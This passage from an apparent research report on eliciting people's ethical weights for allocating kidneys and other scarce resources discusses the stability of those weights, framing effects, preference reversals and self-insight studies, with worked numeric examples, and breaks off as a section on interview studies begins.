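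Repeated questions should be hard to recognise, because people who remember an answer may give it again. The analyst can mix the repeats with new pairs, switch the patients' positions and change the order of the attributes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also changed the names of the people in their dilemmas. For stated weights, the interviewer should redo the swing questions from the start, using the same ranges, without showing people the points they gave earlier.

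Each session should also collect information that participants' choices don't provide. Participants can quickly rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each repeated case. Brouwer and colleagues found that people who felt more certain were more likely to make the same choice again. At the end of the session, researchers can ask participants how they decided, whether they ignored any attributes, how tired they were, and whether they had thought about or discussed the cases since last time. Keswani and colleagues asked about strategy only after the fifth session, which is too late to find out when or why a strategy changed.

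The interviewer can show the person their conflicting answers and ask which they stand by, but should wait until after the last session, because doing this earlier would influence the remaining answers. If the person gives a reason for the new answer and has kept to it since, the analyst should use the later weights. If they had stopped reading some of the lines, the earlier sessions are the better guide. If their answers went back and forth and they can't explain why, the analyst should fit one set of weights to all the sessions and report how noisy the answers were.

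## Changing the scenario or the form of the question

A person's weights may stay the same when they answer the same questions again, yet not hold when the questions change. A transplant service that bases its weights on answers about fictional patients will apply them to real ones, and a designer might want to reuse them for ventilators or housing. If the weights differ between scenarios, whether that counts against them depends on what has changed.

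### What should change and what shouldn't

Sometimes two scenarios differ only in the range of values they cover. Suppose a person's weights are 0.5 for life-years, 0.3 for waiting and 0.2 for dependents, based on a survey about patients who had waited one to seven years. The new patients have waited only one to three years. A year of waiting is still worth 0.05 to this person, so the whole waiting range is now worth 0.1 instead of 0.3. The analyst should therefore change the weights to 0.625, 0.125 and 0.25, so that they sum to 1 again, rather than rely on people to adjust them.

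The new scenario may also differ in a morally relevant fact. If some patients have waited seven years because a hospital lost their paperwork, the person might decide that the service owes them something and value each of those years at 0.08. Someone else might stay at 0.05. Neither is making a mistake, and no formula can predict which value a person will choose, so the analyst has to ask each person.

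A survey can also describe the same scenario differently, for example by giving waiting time as "84 months" instead of "seven years". That change doesn't justify giving waiting more weight.

Exchange rates distinguish these cases more easily than weights do. A new range should change the weights but not the exchange rates. A new fact may change the exchange rates, and the person should be able to say why. New wording should change neither. A single change to a survey can, however, alter more than one of the range, the facts and the wording.

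### Predictions about the patients

Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Predictive Information Affect Human Ethical Preferences?*, asked online workers to choose between kidney candidates in 29 scenarios. Everyone saw whether each candidate had once donated a kidney, how long they had waited and how severe their disease was. A randomly chosen group also saw each candidate's predicted chance of surviving five years after the transplant, which ranged from 72 to 98 per cent.

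When the prediction favoured the candidate people already tended to prefer, the preference became stronger, which is reasonable because survival is relevant. But the predictions also changed people's preferences when both candidates had the same chance of survival. Equal chances should have no effect in a weighted sum, because they cancel out.

Inferred weights may change even when people's values don't, because people guess at facts they aren't given. Suppose the person above isn't told how many years each patient would gain, and assumes that each extra year of waiting shortens a patient's life after the transplant by one year. A year of life is worth 0.02 to this person, so an extra year of waiting appears to be worth only 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. If the person is then told that both patients would gain the same number of years, the apparent value of a year of waiting rises to 0.05. Extra information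 might also make people's choices noisier.

In a second experiment, Narayanan and colleagues varied the source of the prediction. Workers, especially those under 40, relied more on predictions from an AI than from a doctor. The other facts about the candidates also lost more influence when the prediction came from an AI. People who think an AI predicts survival more accurately have a reason to rely on it more. But Narayanan and colleagues suggest that people may treat the AI's prediction as a summary of everything else on the screen. This would be a mistake for past donation, which matters because donors deserve something in return, whatever their chance of survival.

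Feedback on people's own decisions can also affect their judgements. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports some evidence that people changed their judgements about kidney patients after getting such feedback from what they believed was an AI. The feedback was random, so it gave them no reason to change their judgements.

Information can also keep affecting people's priorities after they have seen it. In *Just Resource Allocation*, Kube, Das and colleagues (2022) asked online workers which homeless households should get limited housing assistance. At any one time, people very consistently favoured either the most vulnerable households or those that would benefit most from the help. But having earlier seen numerical predictions of outcomes led people to switch from vulnerability to outcomes about a third of the time. The predictions may have made them notice a consideration they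 had overlooked, or a precise number may have seemed more important than a description. In either case, consistent answers within a session don't show that people would keep the same priorities if the problem were introduced differently.

Narayanan and colleagues warn that people who run surveys could exploit such effects by choosing information that leads respondents to the answer they want. A designer who publishes a set of weights should therefore also publish exactly what respondents saw.

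### Past allocations and expected effects

Most surveys treat each case in isolation, but in real allocation, earlier decisions affect who still needs help. Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, give the example of a New Orleans hospital that could not evacuate all its patients after a storm. Over several days, the staff went from favouring the most vulnerable patients to seeking the greatest overall benefit.

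To study such shifts, Chen and colleagues had 33 online workers each answer 20 questions about a fictional epidemic with too few doses of a cure. Each question compared two plans for giving doses to one group at a time. The groups were older people, the medically vulnerable, caregivers, people who had followed public health advice, military personnel and essential workers. For each plan, participants saw how many people in each group would be cured, would die or would still be at risk.

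The model scores a situation as

R = Σ wᵢ min(xᵢ, cᵢ)

where xᵢ is the share of group i that has had the cure, wᵢ is the group's weight, and cᵢ is the share at which the person thinks the group has had enough. Suppose someone gives caregivers a weight of 0.6 with a threshold of 40 per cent, and older people a weight of 0.4 with a threshold of 90 per cent. When 20 per cent of each group has had the cure, the next doses should go to caregivers. When 50 per cent of each has had it, they should go to older people. Two surveys taken at these two points would find opposite priorities, even though the person followed one rule throughout.

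On average, participants put caregivers first when few people had received the cure. Older people and those who had followed health advice became more important later. Chen and colleagues' sample was too small to establish statistical significance. They also report that the average value of curing more of a group flattened as more of its members received the cure, but this was almost certain to happen because every curve in their model either flattens or stays straight. The participants' written reasons closely matched the inferred priorities, which is better evidence that the model captured what participants cared about.

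The groups also overlapped, so doses for older people would reach many of the medically vulnerable. A person might therefore choose a plan for older people mainly because it would help the medically vulnerable. An analyst who recorded only which group each plan favoured would get the weights wrong.

A survey about kidney allocation should therefore say how the service has allocated kidneys recently. Someone who favours the patients who have waited longest might stop doing so after a year in which nearly every kidney went to them. If the survey leaves this history out, respondents will make their own assumptions about it.

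### Choosing, pricing and matching

Even when the facts are identical, people can give different answers depending on whether they have to choose an option or put a number on it. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this with gambles in 1971 and repeated the experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, describes one pair of bets from the casino:

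| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12 chance of 12 chips | 1/12 chance of 24 chips |
| Riskier bet | 2/12 chance of 79 chips | 10/12 chance of 5 chips |

Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price they would accept for each bet, about 88 per cent set a higher price on the riskier one. So did 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet. This is a preference reversal, in which a person chooses one option but puts a higher value on the other.

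The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed 13 objections and possible flaws, and tried remedies such as paying for performance and letting people say they were indifferent, but the reversals persisted.

Slovic's preferred explanation is compatibility, meaning people give an attribute more weight when its units match those of the answer. A price is an amount of money, so people pricing a bet start from the prize money and adjust too little for the odds. Replacing the money with prizes such as cinema passes and dinners cut the rate of preference reversals from 41 to 24 per cent.

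Something similar happens without gambling. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) compared choosing with matching, in which people fill in a missing number to make two options equally good, as in the trade-off method for eliciting weights. In one of the problems, which Slovic describes, people considered two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. When people chose directly, 67 per cent picked the programme that saved more lives. When other people filled in a missing number, only 4 per cent of their answers implied that they would choose it.

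Tversky and colleagues called their explanation contingent weighting. The weights depend on the task, and the most important attribute counts for more in choosing than in matching. Picking the option that is best on that attribute is easy and gives people a reason they can defend, whereas matching requires them to think about amounts.

For the kidney patients, this effect could reverse the decision. Patient A ranks above patient B only if life-years have more than 2.5 times the weight of waiting, so a person whose trade-off answers give a ratio of 1.67 would favour B. If choosing between the patients raises the ratio above 2.5, the same person will pick A.

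*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (1993) reports that people favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose between options or judged how strongly they preferred one than when they matched options or named a price. Results for rating the options fell in between.

Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that contingent weighting, in which only the weights depend on the task, didn't fit their data on how people judged gambles. Their results suggest that people combine the information differently when they rate a gamble's attractiveness than when they say what they would pay for it. If so, an analyst couldn't convert one kind of answer into the other by adjusting the weights.

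### How much noise can explain

These comparisons all assume that a person with stable preferences would give matching answers. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption is false if one kind of answer is noisier than the other.

Suppose patient A would gain 20 years of life, while patient D would gain ten but has waited three years longer. At the exchange rates above, those three years are worth 7.5 years of life, so A has the stronger claim if A would gain more than 17.5 years. Suppose also that the person's stated break-even point varies around 17.5 with a standard deviation of four years, and that the break-even point behind their choices varies around the same value with a standard deviation of eight. The person will choose A about 62 per cent of the time but state a break-even point below 20, which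 also favours A, about 73 per cent of the time. This 11-point gap looks like a reversal, though the underlying preference is the same.

However, if errors are equally likely in both directions, noise can explain a gap of at most 50 points between the two methods. A person who really prefers A will favour A at least half the time under both, so no individual's two percentages can differ by more than that, and neither can a group's averages. The casino result falls within this limit, because people chose the safer bet about 50 per cent of the time and gave it the higher price about 12 per cent of the time. The road safety gap of 63 points is too large for symmetric noise, at least if the sample percentages are close to the true ones.

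O'Donoghue and colleagues applied similar tests to 323 earlier experiments on risk. In 72 per cent of them, people favoured the safer option more often when choosing between options than when valuing them. Yet even under fairly strict assumptions about noise and differences between people, only 20 per cent of the experiments gave results statistically incompatible with stable preferences.

Preferences weren't necessarily stable in the rest, because these tests can easily miss a real difference. When the researchers used data that linked each person's choices to the same person's valuations, they rejected the hypothesis that average preferences were stable in roughly 80 per cent of 84 sets of experiments. People were more cautious when choosing in about half of the sets and when valuing in the other half, depending partly on the type of gamble. Some of these rejections may be due to the model's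 assumption that preferences and errors are normally distributed, since the valuations were visibly skewed.

Noise is a plausible explanation for many of the classic reversals, but not for all the evidence. The 2026 results come from gambles for money, so the same proportions may not hold for moral choices. Researchers could run the same tests on choices between kidney patients if each participant also stated break-even points.

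### Whether the preferences exist before the question

One view is that people already have preferences about the options and surveys measure them badly. The errors may be random noise or a consistent bias, such as starting from the prize when setting a price for a gamble. Slovic argues instead that people often construct their preferences while answering. Different questions encourage different strategies, such as focusing on the most important attribute, dropping details that seem unimportant, or looking for a reason to justify a choice.

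In a 1991 paper, "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?", the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of positions on how settled people's values are. At one end, people have a settled view on almost any question that a researcher can put clearly. At the other, they have only a few basic values and must work out what those imply for each new question.

| | Existing preferences, badly measured | Preferences constructed while answering |
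|---|---|---|
| Different forms of question | Gaps disappear once the analyst allows for noise and bias | Gaps follow whatever the question draws attention to |
| Familiar and unfamiliar choices | Both should show a stable preference under good enough questions | Unfamiliar choices should be much more changeable |
| Practice and feedback | Everyone's answers return to their own earlier preferences | Answers become consistent, but may settle somewhere new |
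| Seeing one's conflicting answers | People recognise one as a mistake | People have to think about which to adopt |

The noise results favour the first view. The effects of compatibility fit either view, since a bias towards money could distort a preference or help to create one. An experiment on environmental values fits better with the view that people construct their preferences. Slovic reports that 41 per cent of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. Choosing prompts people to look for good reasons, and the reasons for wanting cleaner air are nobler than those for wanting a better computer.

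The evidence on practice is harder to interpret. According to Slovic, economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The traders might have discovered preferences they already had, or they might have learned to avoid the penalties. To find out, researchers would need to train people with different kinds of question and see whether they reached the same preferences.

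The most plausible view is that people form their ethical weights partly before a survey and partly while answering it. They hardly ever change their minds when choosing between kidney patients if one has an obviously better claim, which would be surprising if they had no values beforehand. But few people have ever needed an exact exchange rate between waiting time and years of life, so they probably work one out when someone asks.

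If a survey measures an existing preference with error, an analyst can correct known biases and average several answers. But if people form the preference while answering, averaging a choice and a trade-off answer may produce a number they would never endorse. Slovic cites a proposal that survey designers should act more like architects than archaeologists, helping people build a defensible view one attribute at a time. The designers would then share responsibility for the result and would need to show that people could reach a different answer under the same procedure.

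### Testing weights in a new scenario

Very few studies appear to have used a person's weights from one ethical domain to predict the same person's choices in another. Narayanan and colleagues think their results are very likely to carry over to other scarce medical resources and likely to carry over to social ones such as housing, but they tested only kidneys. The housing study by Kube and colleagues also found that predictions changed people's priorities, but it involved different people, so it can't show whether a person's kidney weights would predict their housing choices.

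Some weights can't carry over from one domain to another, even in principle. The weight a person gives to a year on the kidney list can't be applied to a year on a housing list, because the two kinds of waiting do different harm. At most, a person might give need priority over benefit in both domains. Until someone tests whether people do, designers should elicit new weights for each domain.

Within a domain, an analyst can test the weights before using them. The analyst should first convert them to exchange rates and recalculate them for the new ranges, then list the facts that differ between the scenarios. The analyst should ask respondents which of these differences ought to matter, and why, before anyone sees what the weights imply for the new cases.

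Next, the same people should choose between pairs of patients in the new scenario. The useful pairs are those for which the old weights and a rival set, such as equal weights, predict different choices. For comparison, the analyst also needs to measure how well the old weights predict choices in the original scenario that were not used to estimate them, and how well weights fitted to some choices in the new scenario predict others there.

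| Old weights, original scenario | Old weights, new scenario | New weights, new scenario | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% correct | 78% correct | 80% correct | The weights carry over |
| 80% correct | 65% correct | 80% correct | People weigh the attributes differently in the new scenario |
| 80% correct | 65% correct | 65% correct | The new choices are noisier, or the model leaves something out |

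With 40 choices, a figure of 80 per cent has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the test can detect only large failures in an individual. Pooling choices across people gives a more precise estimate, but only for the group.

To separate the effect of new facts from the effect of presentation, the analyst can give some people, chosen at random, the original cases in different words. If rewording alone lowers accuracy to 65 per cent, a similar drop in the new scenario is not evidence that the new facts matter. Each version should go to a separate group, because people who have already seen a prediction or a different description may be influenced by it when they judge the next set of cases. Some respondents should also answer trade-off questions about the new patients, to show whether the weights depend on the form of the question.

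When answers conflict, respondents should have a chance to resolve the conflict. Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel (1990), in *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, tried this with members of the West German public in two forums on long-term energy policy, which combined group discussion with formal questions about weights. The values participants expressed informally conflicted with those from the formal questions, but they were able to resolve the differences. If a respondent in the kidney scenario says that a long wait counts for more when a lost file caused it, the analyst can add the cause of the wait as an attribute. If the respondent can't give a reason for the change and keeps switching between answers, the analyst should not use the weights in the new scenario.

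## Comparing stated weights with the decisions people make

Stated weights can fail to match a person's decisions because the person doesn't know what influences their choices. The weights can also match the person's choices in a survey but not the ones they would make if they were deciding whether a real patient gets a kidney. Most research studies the first problem, because psychologists can easily compare what people say about their survey choices with the choices themselves.

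### Influences people don't notice

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When people explain a choice, they apply a theory about what usually causes such choices, and their explanation is right only when the theory happens to fit that choice.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it mattered. The researchers accept that some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish.

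Another experiment is closer to a test of stated weights. Participants read the file of a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. Different versions varied five facts, such as whether she had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants judged her intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility, then said how much each fact had influenced each judgement. For intelligence, their average reports correlated at 0.94 with the facts' real effects. For the other three judgements, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14. Observers who had heard only a summary of the facts were about as accurate as the participants, even on intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

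These results are only limited evidence about value profiles. Each correlation comes from group averages for only five facts. Each participant read only one version of the file, so the experiment couldn't compare individuals' reports with their own weights. Also, a kidney survey asks people to consider waiting time, whereas nobody would list a stocking's position as a reason for preferring it. If people do favour the patient on the right, randomising the positions in a survey will turn this bias into noise.

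Other researchers of the period did study individuals, asking each person for many judgements, estimating weights from them by regression and comparing these with the weights the person reported. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, point out that these studies often required more than 100 judgements, which may have tired people or pushed them towards simpler strategies. The regressions also assumed that everyone used a weighted sum, so the reports of people who followed a simpler rule could look inaccurate even if they described that rule perfectly.

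### Homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested self-knowledge with models that allow for such shortcuts. Of the 1,144 Americans in their five studies, 421 acted as observers and 723 each made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, described in a table of nine attributes. The choosers then reported how much they had cared about each attribute and whether they had used any of three shortcuts: relying on a single attribute, giving every attribute they considered the same weight, or noting only which option was better on each attribute.

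The full weighted sum was the best description of only 40 per cent of these people. Even so, most people reported their weights accurately.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
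| Average difference between reported and fitted weights | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The differences in the fourth row are on a scale from −1 to 1. They look small partly because many attributes had weights near zero, which are easy to report. But people also reported their weights well for the attributes that mattered to them. When Morris and colleagues counted only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the average correlations were still 0.71 and 0.80 for homes, though only 0.42 for films. The film attributes came from real ratings of qualities such as plot and dialogue, which probably tend to rise and fall together. That would make the fitted weights less precise, which could explain some of the lower accuracy for films.

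The observers provided the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson asked for. Each observer saw all of one person's choices and earned a bonus for reporting that person's weights accurately. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below that of the people who made the choices. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which suggests that the choosers' advantage did not come from memories of earlier choices in their own lives.

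Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44, much lower than the correlation the study found. Only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

Accuracy still varied greatly between people, and some did worse than chance. None of the tests and questionnaires participants took, including scales of self-reflection and insight, reliably predicted who would be accurate. An analyst therefore can't identify accurate respondents by asking how well they know themselves.

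The choices were between homes or between films, and few people have reason to hide from themselves that they like a big kitchen. Someone choosing between kidney patients might prefer not to know that a patient's drinking had influenced their choice. Morris and colleagues themselves warn that in choices about other people, respondents may not want to recognise or admit their biases.

The conditions also favoured accurate reports, because participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing and gave their weights straight after making 100 choices. A stakeholder who states weights before seeing any cases has no such experience to draw on. Participants also reported the weights they had used, whereas a value profile is supposed to record how much each attribute should count.

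### Schools

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in their study of school choice, *Parental rights or parental wrongs*. They asked people to make 14 choices, each between three fictional high schools that differed in seven attributes, such as graduation rate and test results. Participants then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute.

Average correlations between stated and fitted weights ranged from 0.34 to 0.54 across the four studies. Parents of high-school-aged children did no better than a general sample. The stated and fitted weights favoured different schools in 16 to 21 per cent of choices, depending on the study.

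These correlations aren't directly comparable with those for homes and films. Morris and colleagues correlated each person's nine reported weights with that person's nine fitted weights. Cash and Oppenheimer tested, for each attribute, whether the people who stated a high weight for it also had a high fitted weight.

| | Stated weights for life-years, waiting, dependents | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
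| Person 1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Person 2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |

Each person's stated and fitted weights correlate at more than 0.99, because both people know that life-years matter most to them and dependents least. But Person 2 states a higher weight for life-years than Person 1 and has a lower fitted one. A correlation within each person can be high just because everyone knows what people generally care about, so a correlation across people is needed to test whether stated weights reflect how one person differs from others.

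To find out how high the correlations could have been, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who always chose according to their stated weights. The simulated correlations averaged 0.77 to 0.79, compared with 0.48 to 0.54 for real people in the same three studies. However, the simulated people never made an error, so someone who knew their own weights perfectly but sometimes wavered over a close case would also have scored lower.

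The other study by the same pair helps to separate ignorance from noise. In one experiment, 239 people chose between homes in two sessions, a day or two apart. Their stated weights correlated at 0.76 between the sessions, but their fitted weights at only 0.47. If the errors in the two kinds of weight are unrelated, even perfect self-knowledge would give a correlation between stated and fitted weights of only about

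√(0.76 × 0.47) = 0.60

The observed correlations were 0.54 in the first session and 0.53 in the second, or about 90 per cent of that limit. This calculation probably overstates how close participants came to the limit, because the true limit within a session would be higher if some people's priorities really changed between sessions. But it suggests that unsteady choices, rather than poor self-knowledge, caused much of the gap.

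Stated weights predicted new choices almost as well as weights fitted to people's decisions. In Cash and Oppenheimer's study, the fitted weights predicted about 93 per cent of the choices used to estimate them, but only 83 to 84 per cent of those in the other session. Stated weights predicted 81 to 82 per cent of the choices in the other session. Some of that accuracy came from the fitted model, which the analysis used to work out which levels of each attribute a person preferred.

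### Kidney patients

There is much less evidence on moral choices. Keswani and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between kidney patients over five sessions, then asked those who completed all five how they had decided. These participants rated how strongly each of the eight attributes had influenced them, ranked the attributes and could describe their strategy in writing. The team compared these reports with each attribute's importance in models fitted to the person's choices.

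People who gave the most stable answers to repeated cases had ratings furthest from the fitted importance. Keswani and colleagues think this is because these people used few attributes but reported many as relevant. The evidence for a difference between groups was borderline (p = 0.05), and the groups did not differ significantly in the accuracy of their rankings or written descriptions.

The rating scale itself could have produced this result. Suppose someone considers only waiting time, but rates it 3 and each of the other seven attributes 1. After rescaling, waiting time gets a weight of 0.3 and the others get 0.1 each, although the true weights are 1 and 0. Someone whose true weights are 0.3 and 0.1 could give the same ratings and look perfectly accurate. The scale makes the person with the simple rule look less accurate, even though both people know which attribute matters most to them.

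This would also explain why people who used a single attribute did well in the study of homes and films. Morris and colleagues let them pick one decisive attribute as well as rate all nine. Anyone who collects weights for ethical attributes should offer the same option and make clear that zero is an acceptable answer.

### When the decision is real

People can describe their survey choices accurately and still behave differently when a choice has consequences. In one experiment, Cash and Oppenheimer asked 220 people to choose between three songs based on descriptions of six attributes, such as tempo and how easy the song was to dance to, and then played them all three. Among those whose top ratings did not tie, only 40 per cent most enjoyed the song they had chosen, compared with about 33 per cent expected by chance. Among people who chose a song other than the one they most enjoyed, those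 whose stated and fitted weights differed more lost slightly more enjoyment (a correlation of 0.22). The descriptions may have left out most of what makes a song enjoyable, and a table of facts about a kidney patient also leaves out a lot.

Ebbesen and Konečni (1975), in *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts*, compared how California judges set bail in invented cases and in real hearings. In the invented cases, a defendant's ties to the local area strongly affected the amount. In the real hearings, the amount mainly followed the prosecutor's recommendation, and local ties had little effect of their own.

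This could happen even if judges held the same values in both settings. In the invented cases, the researchers varied local ties and the prosecutor's recommendation separately. In court, the prosecutor may already have taken local ties into account, so a judge who cared about them could give them weight by following the recommendation. A busy judge may also defer to the prosecutor to save time, which would be weak evidence of how much the judge thinks local ties should count.

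English magistrates seem to use simple rules to decide on bail, both in hypothetical cases and in court. The law requires them to consider several factors, including the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's record. Dhami and Ayton (2001), in *Bailing and Jailing the Fast and Frugal Way*, gave magistrates hypothetical cases and found that a rule that often used just one piece of information described their decisions at least as well as weighted models. Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, observed hearings in two London courts and found that a similar rule predicted most decisions from what the prosecution, the police or an earlier court had wanted. A magistrate's stated weights for seriousness and previous record might accurately describe what the magistrate thinks matters, but they would be a poor guide to the magistrate's decisions in court.

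In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) compared what people did in a moral dilemma with what others said they would do. Participants saw five mice in one cage and one in another, and believed that the five were about to get a painful electric shock. They could press a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Of the people who faced this choice, 84 per cent pressed the button, while only 66 per cent of those who imagined it said they would. Participants' answers to standard dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several did not predict whether they pressed the button.

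The study is strong evidence against assuming that people will do what they say, but weaker evidence that hypothetical answers are useless. The standard dilemmas were about killing people and the real choice was about hurting mice, so they differed in subject as well as in whether the decision was real. Evans and Brandt (2019) argued in a commentary that the relevant comparison is whether the answers predict real choices about the mice any worse than they predict hypothetical ones. Also, 84 per cent of people made the same choice, which left little variation to predict. A better test of stated weights would be to give people the same case in hypothetical and real form and check whether the exchange rate between the attributes changes. For instance, people might give more weight to the number of mice when the shock seems real.

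### General values and particular choices

Some AI designers may hope to use a questionnaire about general values instead of asking about particular cases. The best-known questionnaires come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory includes values such as achievement, security and benevolence (concern for the people close to you).

How well such values predict behaviour depends on the value. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) compared people's values with how often they did things that express those values, as reported by themselves or by people who knew them. The links were strong for tradition and stimulation (excitement and novelty), moderate for values such as power and universalism, and weak for benevolence, security, conformity and achievement. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms partly hide the link. If nearly everyone helps their friends because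 others expect it, helping is a poor sign of who values benevolence most.

This is a problem for any system meant to derive ethical decisions from questionnaire scores, since it would need values like benevolence. Like a ranking, the scores don't give exchange rates between values, so they can't show how large a promotion would justify missing a close friend's birthday.

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a 21-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, then presented eight everyday dilemmas that each set two values against each other. For each dilemma, they derived the decision that a person's values favoured by picking the option that fitted the person's higher-scoring value. Participants then chose between three AI advisors. The most popular, with 40 per cent of choices, appealed to the person's higher-scoring value but recommended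 the opposite decision. An advisor that matched both the value and the derived decision was about eight percentage points less popular.

Park and colleagues used the scores to build the advisors and did not try to predict what participants themselves would do, because the same value can support different actions. The result may mean that people like to hear a challenge from someone who shares their priorities. It may also mean that the derived decision was often not the one they would have made. Asking participants for their own decision in each dilemma before they saw any advice would help distinguish these explanations.

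### Measuring the match

The simplest measure is whether stated and fitted weights put the attributes in the same order. A more demanding one is the average weight error:

error = (1/n) × Σ |sᵢ − fᵢ|

Here sᵢ is the stated weight for attribute i and fᵢ is the fitted weight. Neither measure shows whether the two profiles lead to the same decisions. Suppose someone states the usual kidney weights of 0.5 for life-years, 0.3 for waiting and 0.2 for dependents. These weights favour patient B, who has waited longer, over patient A, who would gain more years of life. The table compares them with two possible sets of fitted weights.

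| Fitted weights | Same order as the stated weights? | Average weight error | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.22, 0.18 | Yes | 0.07 | A |
| 0.40, 0.25, 0.35 | No | 0.10 | B |

The first set does better on both measures but reverses the decision. The second has the wrong order and a larger error, but it leads to the same patient getting the kidney as under the stated weights.

Correlations and errors are also harder to interpret because the weights must add up to 1. Raising one weight lowers the others, which can create meaningless correlations. Cash and Oppenheimer deal with this by taking the logarithm of each weight and subtracting the person's average logarithm before comparing the two sets. But logarithms measure ratios, so stating 0.02 instead of 0.01 counts about as much as stating 0.4 instead of 0.2, even though the first error will almost never affect a decision.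 Their distance measure also differs only slightly between good and bad results. Across four kinds of choice, real people averaged 0.31 to 0.37, simulated people with perfect self-knowledge averaged 0.27 to 0.33, and simulated people who chose at random averaged 0.42 to 0.46.

The most useful measure is how many held-out decisions the stated weights predict, meaning decisions that the analyst did not use to fit any weights. The result needs several comparisons to be meaningful. Suppose an analyst gets these figures for one person:

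| Weights used to predict the held-out choices | Correct |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 70% |
| Average of other people's stated weights | 77% |
| The person's own stated weights | 78% |
| The person's own fitted weights | 80% |

The person's stated weights predict their decisions almost as well as the fitted weights do, but other people's weights do nearly as well, so the person's own statement adds hardly anything. If the person gives their usual answer to repeated cases only 82 per cent of the time, the fitted weights are already close to the best any fixed rule could do on such cases.

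If stated and fitted weights favour different options in 16 per cent of cases, only about six of 40 random pairs can show which weights predict decisions better. The analyst should therefore fit weights to one set of choices, then find new pairs on which the stated and fitted weights disagree and present those in a later session. Both sets of weights will look less accurate on these pairs than on ordinary ones, so the analyst should report results for the two types of pair separately.

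The order of the questions also matters. People who state their weights first may try to choose consistently with them, while people who choose first may infer their weights from the choices they remember. Either effect would inflate the match. The analyst can randomly assign half of the participants to state their weights first, and can schedule the two tasks several days apart.

### Interpreting a mismatch

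Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes self-insight studies as two attempts to recover the same policy, one by statistics and one by asking the person. If the results differ, the person may lack insight, or either attempt may have failed.

Even when both attempts succeed, the mismatch doesn't show which set of weights expresses the person's values. In discussing their first school study, Cash and Oppenheimer treat the stated weights as the ones participants "claimed to have preferred", and conclude that parents are likely to choose schools badly. But they had asked people which weights they had used, not which they wanted to use. A parent who says that test results made up 40 per cent of a decision, when the real figure was 20 per cent, has misremembered or misjudged how they decided, but may still have chosen the right school for their child.

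Suppose a respondent to a kidney survey states a weight of zero for patients' drinking habits, but the weight fitted to their choices is 0.15. The fitted weight will probably predict their next choice better. But if they believe that past drinking should never affect who gets a kidney, a policy meant to carry out their considered view should use zero. Conversely, a respondent may state a low weight for dependents because counting them seems unfair to childless patients, then decide when faced with actual families that dependents should count after all.

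Nisbett and Wilson's work gives a reason for caution about asking the respondent to choose between the two sets of numbers, because people may defend whichever set sounds more respectable. It would be better to show the respondent ten pairs of patients on which the two profiles disagree, along with the decision each profile would make, without saying which profile came from their statements and which from their choices. The respondent can then say which decisions they would want a transplant service to follow, and why. If they mostly side with one profile, and do so again with new pairs a week later, that is a better reason to use it than its having come from a questionnaire or a model.

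## Thresholds, rules and conflicts that a weighted sum leaves out

A person's stated weights can closely match the weights fitted to their choices and still misdescribe how they decide, because both sets of weights rest on the assumption that the person adds up weighted attributes. Researchers can rarely tell from a list of choices whether that assumption is true, so some have asked people to explain their choices aloud.

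### How people explain their choices

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was writing rules for kidney allocation. They said which attributes should count, then chose between two patients in each of three pairs and gave their reasons.

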